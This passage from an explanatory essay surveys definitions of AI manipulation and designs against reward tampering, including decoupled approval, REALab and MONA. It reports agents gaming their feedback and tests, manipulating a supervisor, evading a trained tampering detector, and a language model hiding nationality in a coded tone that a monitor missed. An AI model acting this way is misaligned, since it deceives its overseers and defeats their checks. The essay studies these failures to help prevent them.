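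| Made a commitment that cost no money | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up bonus money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

In public policy, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative techniques but did not clearly change any outcome. People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it made them doubt their environment or maligned others. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when people were already resisting. No technique was clearly associated with what people did.

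The results don't show how much of the influence was manipulation. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments. The comparison with cards also doesn't show how much of the influence came from having a conversation, since people may learn more when they can ask questions. A conversation in which the model openly argued for the same side would be a better comparison.

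The study has other limits, most of which the researchers point out. The setting was artificial and the stakes were low. The researchers tested text conversations between one person and one model, not influence on groups or highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people. They had checked the AI judge only on public policy, so they didn't count techniques in the other two subjects. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, which may partly explain why the model did poorly there.

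Its influence varied by country as well as by subject. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* also found that models had no stable tendency to manipulate, so a developer can't assume a robot that passes a test about investments will be honest about inspections.

Neither of the study's measurements would identify what is wrong with the robot's message. The message contains none of the eight techniques, so the count would be zero. Surveys before and after the message would show that the supervisor now values inspections less. But they would show the same if the scheduling program had sent her the figures, or if a colleague had persuaded her with a complete and honest argument.

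A better test for the penalty would combine trickery with intent. An engineer could give the supervisor the missing fact and see whether she changes her mind, then compare what the robot reports when inspections affect its points with what it reports when they don't. Suppose it mentions deterrence in 45 of 50 reports when inspections don't affect its points, but in only 5 of 50 when they do. That difference would be strong evidence that the points influence which facts it gives her, and she would have grounds to press the button.

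The scheduling program might fail the first check, but it would pass the second, because gaining points has no effect on what it reports. Its designers could add the missing fact to the report. Both checks need an engineer who can discover what the robot left out. Even with such an engineer, the first check would miss a change in what the supervisor cares about.

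## Testing a definition of manipulation against cases

Unlike an engineer who compares the robot's reports by hand, a designer who wants to build a ban on manipulation into the robot needs an exact definition, because a program has to apply it to cases nobody has looked at. Researchers have considered at least five such definitions, and five things the robot might do in the office show how they differ.

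A good definition of manipulation would exclude two cases: the robot keeps explaining how to recognise a forged log entry until the supervisor can do it, or it warns her about a gas leak so that she sends everyone home. It would include three others. The robot might flatter her about her sharp eye until she stops double-checking. It might tell her that 60 inspections found no tampering, but omit that the inspections deterred the robot from tampering. Or it might be such pleasant company that the gap she tolerates between the register and the log grows by a point a week.

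| Would this count as manipulation? | Teaching | Warning | Flattery | Selective truth | Slow change of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answer | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If her values differ from what they would be had the robot done nothing | Only if it changes her values | No | Only if it changes her values | No | Yes |
| If her understanding doesn't improve | No | No | If it leaves her with false beliefs | Depends on how she is tested | No |
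| If the robot aims at what she ends up believing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the robot aims at it |
| If it moves her away from what she would conclude on reflection | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reflection has a definite result |
| If she judges it to be manipulation | No | No | If she sees through it | If she learns the missing fact | If she judges it in advance |

### What she would value if the robot had done nothing

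Max Harms, who studies how to build AI that people can correct, proposed the first rule in 2024. Let V be a person's values, π the AI's way of behaving, and π₀ the policy of doing nothing. His measure is the similarity between two probability distributions:

sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

It equals 1 if the AI makes no difference to what the person is likely to value, and falls toward 0 as the distributions differ more. He suggests e^(−D) as one version, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

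Suppose the supervisor has a 90 per cent chance of still being strict about records at the end of the year if the robot stays in its dock, and a 50 per cent chance if it works beside her. D is then about 0.51 and the similarity is 0.6. The similarity would also be 0.6 if the robot had given her a fair-minded course on the ethics of punishment that had the same effect. Harms acknowledged this problem. His measure would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy, and he offered it only because he knew of nothing better.

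In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant a person's basic values, not their plans. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection.

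Harms's distinction allows the gas warning, but it also allows the selective report, because the supervisor still wants an honest register and only her belief about how to get one has changed. Harms's full formula also measures how much power people have, so it might detect her loss of control. But he later concluded that the formula would give an agent a reason to take over the Earth.

Doing nothing is also an odd baseline. Suppose that if the robot had stayed in its dock, a salesman would have convinced the supervisor that sloppy records don't matter. A robot that warned her about him would score badly, because her values would then differ from the baseline, while one that turned him away and gave his speech itself would score a perfect 1. Harms agreed that his measure has this flaw, and that in the extreme an AI might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have manipulated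 them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses the same baseline but tries to leave room for helpful influence. It proposes allowing only behaviour that every version of a person, influenced or not, would rate at least as highly as inaction. In two of the paper's examples, only inaction meets this standard. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect this to happen often in practice. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want designers to set limits on it instead of trying to prevent it.

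### Whether she understands more

Armstrong suggested in 2019 that explanation and manipulation may differ only in whether the person ends up understanding the situation better. A reader replied with an example involving two options, which shows that this difference isn't enough to tell them apart.

In an office version of the example, the supervisor can inspect in the morning or the evening. She expects to find one fault per visit in the morning and two in the evening. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she goes in the evening. The robot then shows her genuine records of evening visits and nothing about mornings.

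| | Her morning estimate | Her evening estimate | Her choice | Faults she actually finds per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | Evening | 2/3 |
| After many evening records | 1 | 2/3 | Morning | 1/2 |
| After many records of both | 1/2 | 2/3 | Evening | 2/3 |

She now makes the worse choice, even though every record is true and her beliefs about the world have become more accurate. The sum of her squared errors falls from about 2.03 to 0.25.

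A few records are enough to do this. If each one carries as much weight as her starting estimate, and they average 2/3, her evening estimate after n records is

(2 + 2n/3) / (1 + n),

which drops below 1 at the fourth record. If the robot had shown her equal numbers of morning and evening records, with the morning ones averaging 1/2, evenings would have stayed ahead throughout.

The reader thought that doing this intentionally should count as manipulation. But a colleague who had only the evening records could have misled her by accident, as the scheduling program might have.

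The robot's designer might instead score information by how much it helps the supervisor decide. Economists calculate the standard measure of this, the value of information, from the recipient's own beliefs, so it is never negative. The supervisor would therefore expect the evening records to help her or make no difference, and only someone who knew the true averages could predict that they would hurt. Scoring by benefit could also label too much as manipulation, because a true fact may do nothing but make someone sad, and telling them isn't obviously manipulative.

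A test of understanding would also miss the slow change in her values, because she could know that the register and the log disagree but no longer care.

### Whether the robot was steering her

Under the third rule, an AI may give people relevant information but must not aim at any particular conclusion. This rule does separate the robot from the colleague. The engineer can test for such an aim by comparing the robot's reports when inspections affect its points with its reports when they don't, as described earlier.

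Byrnes thinks this rule matches people's intuitions well, but he rejects it because it would rule out good teaching. He wants future AI systems to discover important truths and explain them. He compares the ideal system to a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for clearer ways to correct their mistakes. An AI that didn't care what people believed afterwards would be hard to understand and not much help. For example, a robot would comply with the rule if it recorded the gas leak on page 40 of the log and didn't care whether the supervisor read it.

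One comment on his essay proposes that the AI should aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not for them to accept the conclusion. The robot could then make sure that the supervisor knows what the gas alarm means and leave the decision to her. This would let the robot teach her, but it would still choose what to teach, so she could fully understand both of its figures about the 60 inspections and never think of deterrence.

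Another comment suggests allowing an AI to answer people's questions as long as it ignores what they will do with the answers. It could sometimes also argue for a result it wanted, if it did so openly and with arguments that people can follow. A third comment points out that sincerely believing a conspiracy theory feels the same from the inside as being the disagreeable nerd, so an AI that tries hard to correct people is only as reliable as its own beliefs.

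The rule also leaves out influence that nobody aims for. If training rewarded the robot for a pleasant manner, that manner could gradually lower the supervisor's standards even if nobody planned it. A designer could count training as a kind of aiming, but the rule would then be as broad as Klenk's account.

### What she would conclude on reflection

The fourth rule compares the supervisor with an imaginary copy of herself who has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Under this rule, influence that moves her toward the copy's conclusions is counsel, and influence that moves her away from them is manipulation. In theory, the rule gives the right answer in all five cases.

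Byrnes takes the idea seriously but doubts that the copy's conclusions are well defined. A person with infinite time might go mad, and it isn't clear how many people would reach true beliefs even under ideal conditions. If the supervisor could end up strict or lenient depending on which book she read first, the robot could push her either way and claim to be helping. Byrnes also worries that an AI that follows people's idealised conclusions might refuse to let the actual people correct it.

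The Alignment Research Center has sketched a version that doesn't need a single end point. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who has low confidence in this reading, understands it as follows. The AI considers all the actions it could take and the person's possible future selves after each one. It takes an action only if those selves would on the whole approve. Suppose an advertisement could make anyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but most of the others could ask an honest AI what that world would be like, and would object. The AI therefore wouldn't show the advertisement.

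This takes the decision away from the self whom the AI has influenced, but someone still has to decide how to weight the possible futures. In another of the commenter's examples, one experience would make a person care about cats one unit more, and no other experience would make them care less. If the futures with and without that experience have equal weight, the person ends up caring half a unit more.

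Kanwal and Tran use a simpler test of endorsement. They measure how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences, and cap that dissatisfaction. A supervisor who has come to accept a gap of 52 points would be perfectly satisfied. As Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person is by definition happy with the result. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on how far a system may shift someone's beliefs and preferences, and in this case only those limits could rule out the manipulation.

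Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, looks at the process of changing one's mind instead of the end point. He uses "legitimacy" for whatever makes reasoning good in general, with logical validity as one example. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he connects it to a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

This means that if I learned I would later be 80 per cent confident of something, I should be 80 per cent confident of it now. People don't trust all their future opinions this way. For example, they expect to forget what they had for lunch and to judge badly when drunk. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it comes from a process the person would trust. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in what they want as legitimate.

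The supervisor could apply this before the robot starts work. Suppose she learned that in a year she would accept gaps of 52 points. She might trust that later judgement if it came from experience with harmless faults, but not if it came from the robot's charm. Demski doesn't offer a general rule for telling the two apart, and expects any full answer to be as complicated as human values.

### What she would call manipulation herself

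A designer could give up on a formula and rely on people's own judgement of which influences are acceptable. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish permissible changes in preferences from manipulation, and stress people's preferences about how their own preferences change. For example, someone might welcome a system that gave her a taste for long novels but not one that gave her a taste for gambling. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a recommender system must learn these higher-level preferences to respect its users' autonomy.

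One comment on Byrnes's essay points out that people already consent to deliberate influence from therapists and coaches. But some of those clients later feel manipulated. A person who consents predicts that she will be glad of the change, but she may be wrong.

Another commenter proposed telling an AI to avoid anything he would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. For example, the AI might admit that it likes pink ponies and keeps describing possible futures in ways that make ponies look appealing, and he could then tell it to stop. A critic replied that the AI could prevent him from asking, or arrange for somebody else to ask instead. The commenter was assuming an AI that really wants to follow the instruction, while the critic was assuming one that wants ponies and treats the instruction as an obstacle. Asking for reports helps much more with the first kind of AI.

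Byrnes worries that if an AI learns what is acceptable from human judgement and culture, and can gradually shift both, they may not restrain it for long. He isn't sure how serious this problem is, because the AI might notice that it was shifting people's standards and regard that as wrong.

### Whether a definition can leave out values

Each of these rules requires someone to make a value judgment, such as which facts are relevant or what counts as good reflection. Armstrong argued in 2019 that this is unavoidable.

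He imagined a well-meaning AI that wants to explain something important to someone who knows less. It will simplify, leave out details, emphasise what helps and play down what would only confuse. A skilled manipulator does the same. Requiring the AI to tell the truth doesn't distinguish the two, because it could tell people the whole truth and still manipulate them through the order in which it presents the facts. If the difference lies in how well people understand the matter afterwards, someone has to measure that understanding, and an AI rewarded for the result is again aiming at a particular state of mind.

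A commenter objected that teachers can measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He generally likes the changes education brings, but it often makes people respect tradition less, and he can see why people with different values object.

In a formal example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. The paper notes that the influence can look desirable under a different story with the same mathematical structure. For instance, the AI might be coaxing Bob into exercise that he dreads now but will value once he is fit. A definition of manipulation that used only the ratings and the transitions between Bob's two states would have to treat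 both stories alike. A richer model might distinguish them by recording how the AI changed his mind, but someone would still have to say which methods are acceptable.

The reader who had prompted Armstrong's argument wasn't persuaded. He had claimed only that a specification of manipulation might plausibly exist, and he said the failure of naive attempts doesn't prove that none exists. That is correct, but it doesn't give a designer a specification to use. Another commenter proposed defining explanation and forbidding everything else, as security engineers list the programs that may run instead of those that may not. Armstrong thought explanation could probably be defined, but he wasn't confident that anyone could define it in a way that excludes manipulation.

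He didn't consider the situation hopeless, because designers can still ban extreme practices without knowing exactly where the boundary lies, and an AI whose values are close to ours has less reason to manipulate us. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### Byrnes's argument about free will

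Byrnes suspects that the problem is the concept of manipulation itself. He was looking for what John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, calls a "True Name", a definition precise enough to hold up when a powerful AI optimises for it. He currently guesses that manipulation has no True Name, or at least none that would help with aligning AI.

His argument begins with how people explain behaviour. When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict each movement of the hand, but we can predict that the coffee will reach the mouth. We explain this by saying the person wants coffee, and we treat the wanting as if it had no cause. If we learn of a cause, such as a hormone released by an empty stomach, the choice seems a little less free.

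Byrnes thinks we recognise manipulation by tracing an action back to the person whose will started it. If Bob lies to me about what a button does and I press it, we trace the press to Bob's will instead of mine. But no one's will is really a starting point, because everything a person wants has earlier causes, including other people. The better an observer can predict someone, the harder it is to say which actions are truly that person's own.

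That would matter for an AI with a goal of not manipulating people, because it might stop using the concept the goal depends on as it learned to predict people in detail. Byrnes compares this to an engineer who feels that the moon is following her home at night but ignores that impression when she calculates a flight path. He adds that people who become good at influencing others rarely conclude that they are manipulators. They call what they do counsel or leadership, and an AI might do the same while gradually moving society's standards toward its own goal.

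Harms's distinction between values and plans is one answer to this, because it doesn't need an uncaused will. One part of the mind models the world, and another judges how good the possible outcomes are. When Harms learned on his drive home that an accident had closed the road, he took a detour. The news changed his model of the world but not how he judged outcomes. Both parts have causes, and an observer could in principle check which of them a conversation had altered. Byrnes accepted that he had overlooked this middle ground, but he still considers it too abstract to install as a goal in the brain-like AI he studies. He makes no claim about language models.

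Another comment borrows from control theory. A thermostat controls temperature because it pushes the actual temperature toward the chosen one. Its behavior is fully caused, yet we can say what it controls for and whether someone has changed the setting. Byrnes replied that a confused everyday idea can exist beside a similar idea that is well defined. If so, the confusion he describes doesn't rule out a usable definition, but it does mean that designers can't assume one exists just because the everyday word feels clear.

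Wentworth gave a more ambitious reply. He argued that a general intelligence probably works by splitting problems into smaller ones and solving them in separate parts of itself. A part working on one problem could often do better by taking over the part working on another, but if this happened all the time, the system would fail at anything complicated. He concluded that a working intelligence must have some rule that stops its parts from manipulating one another, and that the same rule might apply between an AI and a person.

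Byrnes doubted that minds contain such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater before going out keeps the evening in mind, and so doesn't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. A follow-up comment pointed out that people sometimes become absorbed in a small task and forget its purpose, which suggests that any such rule works imperfectly in humans.

Wentworth called his argument frustratingly non-constructive, since it suggests that a rule exists without identifying it. The rule might also not carry over to people. The parts of a mind get their tasks from the larger plan, so the rule has fixed tasks to protect. But the supervisor is still working out what she wants, and Byrnes thinks that when people object to manipulation, they object partly to how someone else has interfered with that process.

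### What a workable definition has to include

A designer who needs a rule before researchers settle this dispute can avoid the failures above, starting by choosing which human variables to protect. The selective report changes one of the supervisor's beliefs, the flattery changes how carefully she checks, and the pleasant company changes what she cares about. A rule that protects only basic values would not cover the report, while a rule that protects only understanding would not cover the change in values. Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs and preferences separately, and divide preferences into layers, from passing wants to lasting values. A designer could then allow a warning to change beliefs a great deal but treat a sudden change in values from the same conversation as suspicious.

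The rule also needs a baseline other than silence, since a robot that says nothing about a gas leak leaves the supervisor as she would have been without the robot. For a single message, the designer could reuse the earlier comparison with a copy of the robot, this time one that gains nothing from her decision. That copy would report the leak, but the comparison wouldn't show what her values would have been after a year without the robot.

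Neither the truth of the robot's statements nor their results are enough to identify manipulation, so the rule has to depend on the robot's methods. In the two-option example, true records led to a worse choice. A lie can also turn out well. If the robot invents a gas leak to get the supervisor out of the way and the roof then falls on her office, the lie has protected her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes rational persuasion as open about its goals and successful only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. The supervisor would find no errors in the evening records themselves, so she would also need to know how the robot had selected them.

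A ban on steering would punish the robot for teaching its supervisor to recognise a forged log entry, unless the ban made an exception for teaching. The exception could cover efforts to help her understand, provided the robot works equally hard to explain evidence that would lower its score.

The rule has to limit the total change, because influence can be gradual. If it allowed each week's conversations to raise the gap she tolerates by up to two points, a rise of one point a week would never break it. The limit has to apply whether or not the robot planned the change. This will sometimes stop her from learning that a larger gap is harmless, so she needs a way to raise the limit without involving the robot.

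The designer also has to decide whose judgement counts, and at what time. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then later asks for fast food. Counting only her first judgement means she can never change her mind, while counting only her last rewards the assistant for soothing away her worries about her health. Scoring each moment by what she wants at that moment doesn't help, because the reward gained after an unwelcome change can outweigh the penalty for causing it. In Bob's case, the AI loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and gains 100 each time after that, so it comes out ahead from the third time on. One way to avoid all three problems is to ask people in advance which kinds of process they would trust to change their minds, and to let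 them revise the answer under conditions that the AI doesn't control. Other people affected may also need a say, such as everyone in the building in the gas example, since they all breathe the gas.

Even a definition that met all these conditions would fail if the supervisor had to apply it after a year with the robot, because she would see nothing wrong with a gap of 52 points. Comparing her verdicts with her first ones and with those of a colleague who has never met the robot, as suggested earlier, only partly solves this. Her first verdicts won't cover new kinds of tampering. If the colleague's verdict affects the robot's points, the robot also gains by influencing the colleague, unless the designer removes that incentive.

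## Removing the incentive instead of punishing the act

A penalty lowers the reward for some ways of pursuing the agent's objective but leaves the objective unchanged. A designer can instead change what the agent optimises, so that it gains nothing by tampering, whether or not anyone notices. One example is the repair described earlier, which gives an agent the goal that people would have given it under a default policy. Other designs change how the agent scores its plans or which of its actions the supervisor judges.

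### Scoring plans with the present reward function

An observation-utility agent scores each plan with its current utility function. Daniel Dewey described such agents in 2011, and Jürgen Schmidhuber used a similar idea in 2007 for a program that could rewrite any of its own code, including its reward function. Everitt and colleagues analyse the idea as "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function.

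An ordinary agent at step k looks for the plan with the highest total of

R(S_t; Θ_t)

over all later steps t. S_t is the state of the world at that step, and Θ_t stands for the reward parameters in force by then. If the agent can change the parameters, it can raise its total without improving the world. The redesigned agent adds up

R(S_t; Θ_k)

instead, so the parameters in force now score every future step.

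In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, flipping the rock parameter raised the value of a goal area with one of each from 0 points to 2. If the present parameters determine the score, that area is worth 0 whether or not the parameter is flipped, and the diamond alone is worth 1. The agent therefore gains nothing by stepping on the tile that flips the parameter, however well it could hide the change.

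The agent may still have an incentive to protect its reward function from correction. In another version of the grid, the function rewards rocks by mistake, and a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that expects its later self to follow the corrected function will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if the present function would guide all its later actions. This agent has no incentive to avoid the user, and in their example it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. A supervisor who expects to find mistakes in the reward function needs this kind of agent, although the agent won't protect the function from accidental damage.

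The guarantee depends on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The agent also has to predict future states well enough to score them.

Input tampering needs a separate remedy. Bill Hibbard proposed one in 2012, which is to base reward on what the agent believes instead of what its camera shows. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that one version of an agent's world model might store 90 per cent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the earlier version would then favour the opposite behaviour. Their results concern ideal agents in small grids, and they left practical training methods for later work.

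None of this solves the hard problem of wireheading. Suppose the robot's current reward function gives points for how satisfied the supervisor is at six o'clock. A plan to flatter her doesn't change that function, which scores the plan highly because she will be satisfied. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski notes that designers must somehow define how much a person likes a plan, and that an agent can usually manipulate whatever they choose.

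### Letting the present supervisor judge the plan

Demski sees approval-directed agents, which Christiano proposed in 2014, as the same approach applied to people. Byrnes (2026) explains the parallel in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. An agent that maximises a person's evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash them. If plans are instead scored by the person's present judgement, a plan to brainwash them generally gets a low score, because they haven't been brainwashed yet.

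Suppose the robot considers telling the supervisor that the register often shows odd numbers. If it judges this plan by predicting the verdict she will give this evening, the plan looks good, because by then she will believe the claim. The plan looks bad if the robot instead considers what she would think now of a plan to lower her guard.

Demski identified two difficulties with this design, and Byrnes thinks both are still open. The supervisor can't inspect every plan. A person in ordinary life considers several plans a second, and Byrnes expects useful AI work to involve billions or trillions of evaluations. The agent therefore needs a learned model to judge plans in her place, and that model may be wrong. Even rare errors matter if the agent considers many plans. If the model approves one harmful plan in 100,000, it will approve about ten when the agent considers a million harmful plans.

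The other difficulty is that the supervisor may not understand the plan. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers an experiment whose description the supervisor can't understand. She could perhaps judge the finished device, but under this design she has to give her opinion before the device exists. One reader suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the stand-in understands. That might help with unfamiliar ideas, but it would also reward explanations that only seem clear.

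Christiano proposed a family of methods called iterated distillation and amplification, in which AI systems help a person judge and developers train new systems on the results. Byrnes doubts that these methods would work well and looks to human psychology instead. In his example, Alex is proud of his honesty and admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but a plan to trick Hugh into thinking him honest repels Alex as soon as he considers it, because he imagines what Hugh would think of the plan.

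If Byrnes is right about Alex, a capable mind can evaluate its plans by imagining how someone would judge them now. Byrnes accepts that Alex may still deceive Hugh if other motives are stronger. Alex also relies on his own idea of Hugh, and a reader asked what would correct that idea if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he has no plan for aligning AI and offers the case only as a clue to how such motives work.

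### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Developers train an approval-directed agent through the same feedback channel as any other agent. If the robot jolts the register just as the supervisor's approval arrives, training may reinforce the jolt. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a small change to the algorithm that prevents this under certain conditions.

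At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It observes the current state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy π, and separately draws a query k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a and asks the supervisor how much she approves of k.
4. It receives her answer, which a may have corrupted.
5. It changes its parameters by step size × answer × ∇ log π(k | s).

The last line is the training rule Turner analysed, except that it adjusts the probability of the action she judged instead of the one the robot took.

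Suppose she gives cleaning 1 point and jolting the register 0, and a jolt adds 100 to whatever answer arrives next. Four combinations are possible:

| What the robot does | What she judges | Answer that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans | Cleaning | 1 |
| Cleans | Jolting | 0 |
| Jolts | Cleaning | 101 |
| Jolts | Jolting | 100 |

If she always judged the action the robot had just taken, cleaning would earn 1 point and jolting 100. If the action she judges is instead drawn separately from the action the robot takes, with equal chances for each, her average answer is 51 for cleaning and 50 for jolting. Cleaning leads by one point, as it would if the robot couldn't reach the register. This lead doesn't depend on how often the robot jolts, because the extra 100 points are equally likely to be added to her answer about either action.

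The supervisor gave jolting a 0 because it doesn't clean anything, so she doesn't have to know that it is a form of tampering. The proof is about the average change that training makes to the agent, so it holds whether or not the agent wants approval. It is therefore useful against influence that training selects for as well as influence that the agent plans.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer, whatever the query. A jolted register fits, as would a pleasant manner that led the supervisor to rate everything three points higher, but persuasion about a particular act doesn't. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the feedback for queries about that same action, and they think such actions make their assumption too strong for many real settings.

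For example, the robot might give a speech about how useful its speeches are. Suppose the supervisor normally gives speeches 0 points but gives them 10 if she has just heard one. If the robot makes a speech on a fraction p of occasions, queries about speeches earn 10p points on average. Cleaning earns 1 point, so training discourages speeches while p is below 0.1 and encourages them once it is higher. If one speech persuades her permanently, every later query about speeches earns 10 points and the separate draws give no protection.

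The method also makes the supervisor's job harder. She has to judge actions that she won't see the agent carry out, and she has to consider their long-term consequences, because the agent maximises approval one step at a time.

### Tests with movable feedback

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world, built to test such designs, in which the agent can physically disturb its own feedback. Each feedback value is stored as the distance between two blocks. Pushing one block changes the value temporarily, and pushing the other changes it permanently. The blocks stand for any part of a feedback channel that an agent can influence, including a user's preferences.

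In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the value the feedback program had written.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
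| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty experiment is the closest this literature comes to a direct test of the cleaning robot's button. The researchers trained a neural network to detect tampering from labelled examples, subtracted points in proportion to its estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that estimate passed 50 per cent. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each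 a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

In the payoff model's terms, d was close to 1 for the tampering the detector could recognise and much lower for the kind the agent found. The result shows that a detector with a perfect record can be almost useless as a deterrent. Rates for the ordinary agents varied by about 20 points between training runs, so the rise from 78 to 84 per cent doesn't show that the penalty made matters worse.

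The agents that received approval for the action they had just taken mostly collected apples, and tampered when their route took them near a block. Because they looked only one step ahead, they had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they still had a reason to use one within reach. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the rate fell to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent whose reward was secure, so the tampering that remained may be mostly accidental bumps.

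These tests favour decoupling in some ways. A neural network that had learned the task from the true reward supplied the approval. It did so over roughly 100 million training steps, and no human supervisor could answer that many queries. The agents could move blocks, but they couldn't persuade anyone to approve a particular action. Kumar and colleagues also caution that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working.

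A decoupled agent has no aversion to tampering, so it may damage its feedback as a side effect of doing something useful. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest combining decoupling with a detector, so that a penalty discourages the tampering the detector catches and the agent gains nothing from the rest. Developers can also keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system.

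### Optimising one step at a time

An agent that looks one step ahead will not prepare today for tampering tomorrow, but it also won't start any useful work that takes longer than a step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by giving the agent credit for future usefulness as the supervisor foresees it. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

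r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help later. Nothing that happens after the step changes the score.

In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path from the agent's present action to its later rewards. The agent no longer gains by preparing a later act of tampering, even one the supervisor could never detect. But Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the agent still has an incentive to control the approval for its present action, such as by making a person think the action will turn out well. MONA therefore addresses only multi-step plans, and single-step manipulation requires other methods.

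They tested it on sensor tampering in a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and collect 2 points. The extra point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera.

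With a one-step horizon and approval from a supervisor who knew how to do the task properly, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, the tampering returned. In a version with neural networks, the agent tampered in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it tampered in none and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

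*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that ideal supervisor with a learned one. Heath trained one classifier to estimate the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour and another the chance that it was part of tampering, and used the difference between the two estimates as approval. His best agent never tampered, but it completed the task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

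Heath's training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most of them only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to tamper, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence of safety. His supervisor had also learned from examples of this tampering, which a real supervisor might not have. The experiment does not show whether an imperfect supervisor can give approval that is both safe and useful.

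Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its code was easy to write but mostly wrong. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones.

In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide on the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The monitor almost never penalised summaries from either training method. But the ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to base its decision on the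 tone. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

A supervisor who looked only at the penalties would have seen no difference between the two models. The penalty did not necessarily teach the model to hide nationality, though. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used the hidden code. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

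The result depended on the source of the approval. When the researchers based it on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden code returned because the summariser had learned to influence the copy. Approval therefore has to be a forecast of whether a plan seems good, made without seeing the outcome. Even a forecast can fail if the supervisor delegates it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market whose traders notice the hidden code, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the supervisor to approve the summary without knowing why.

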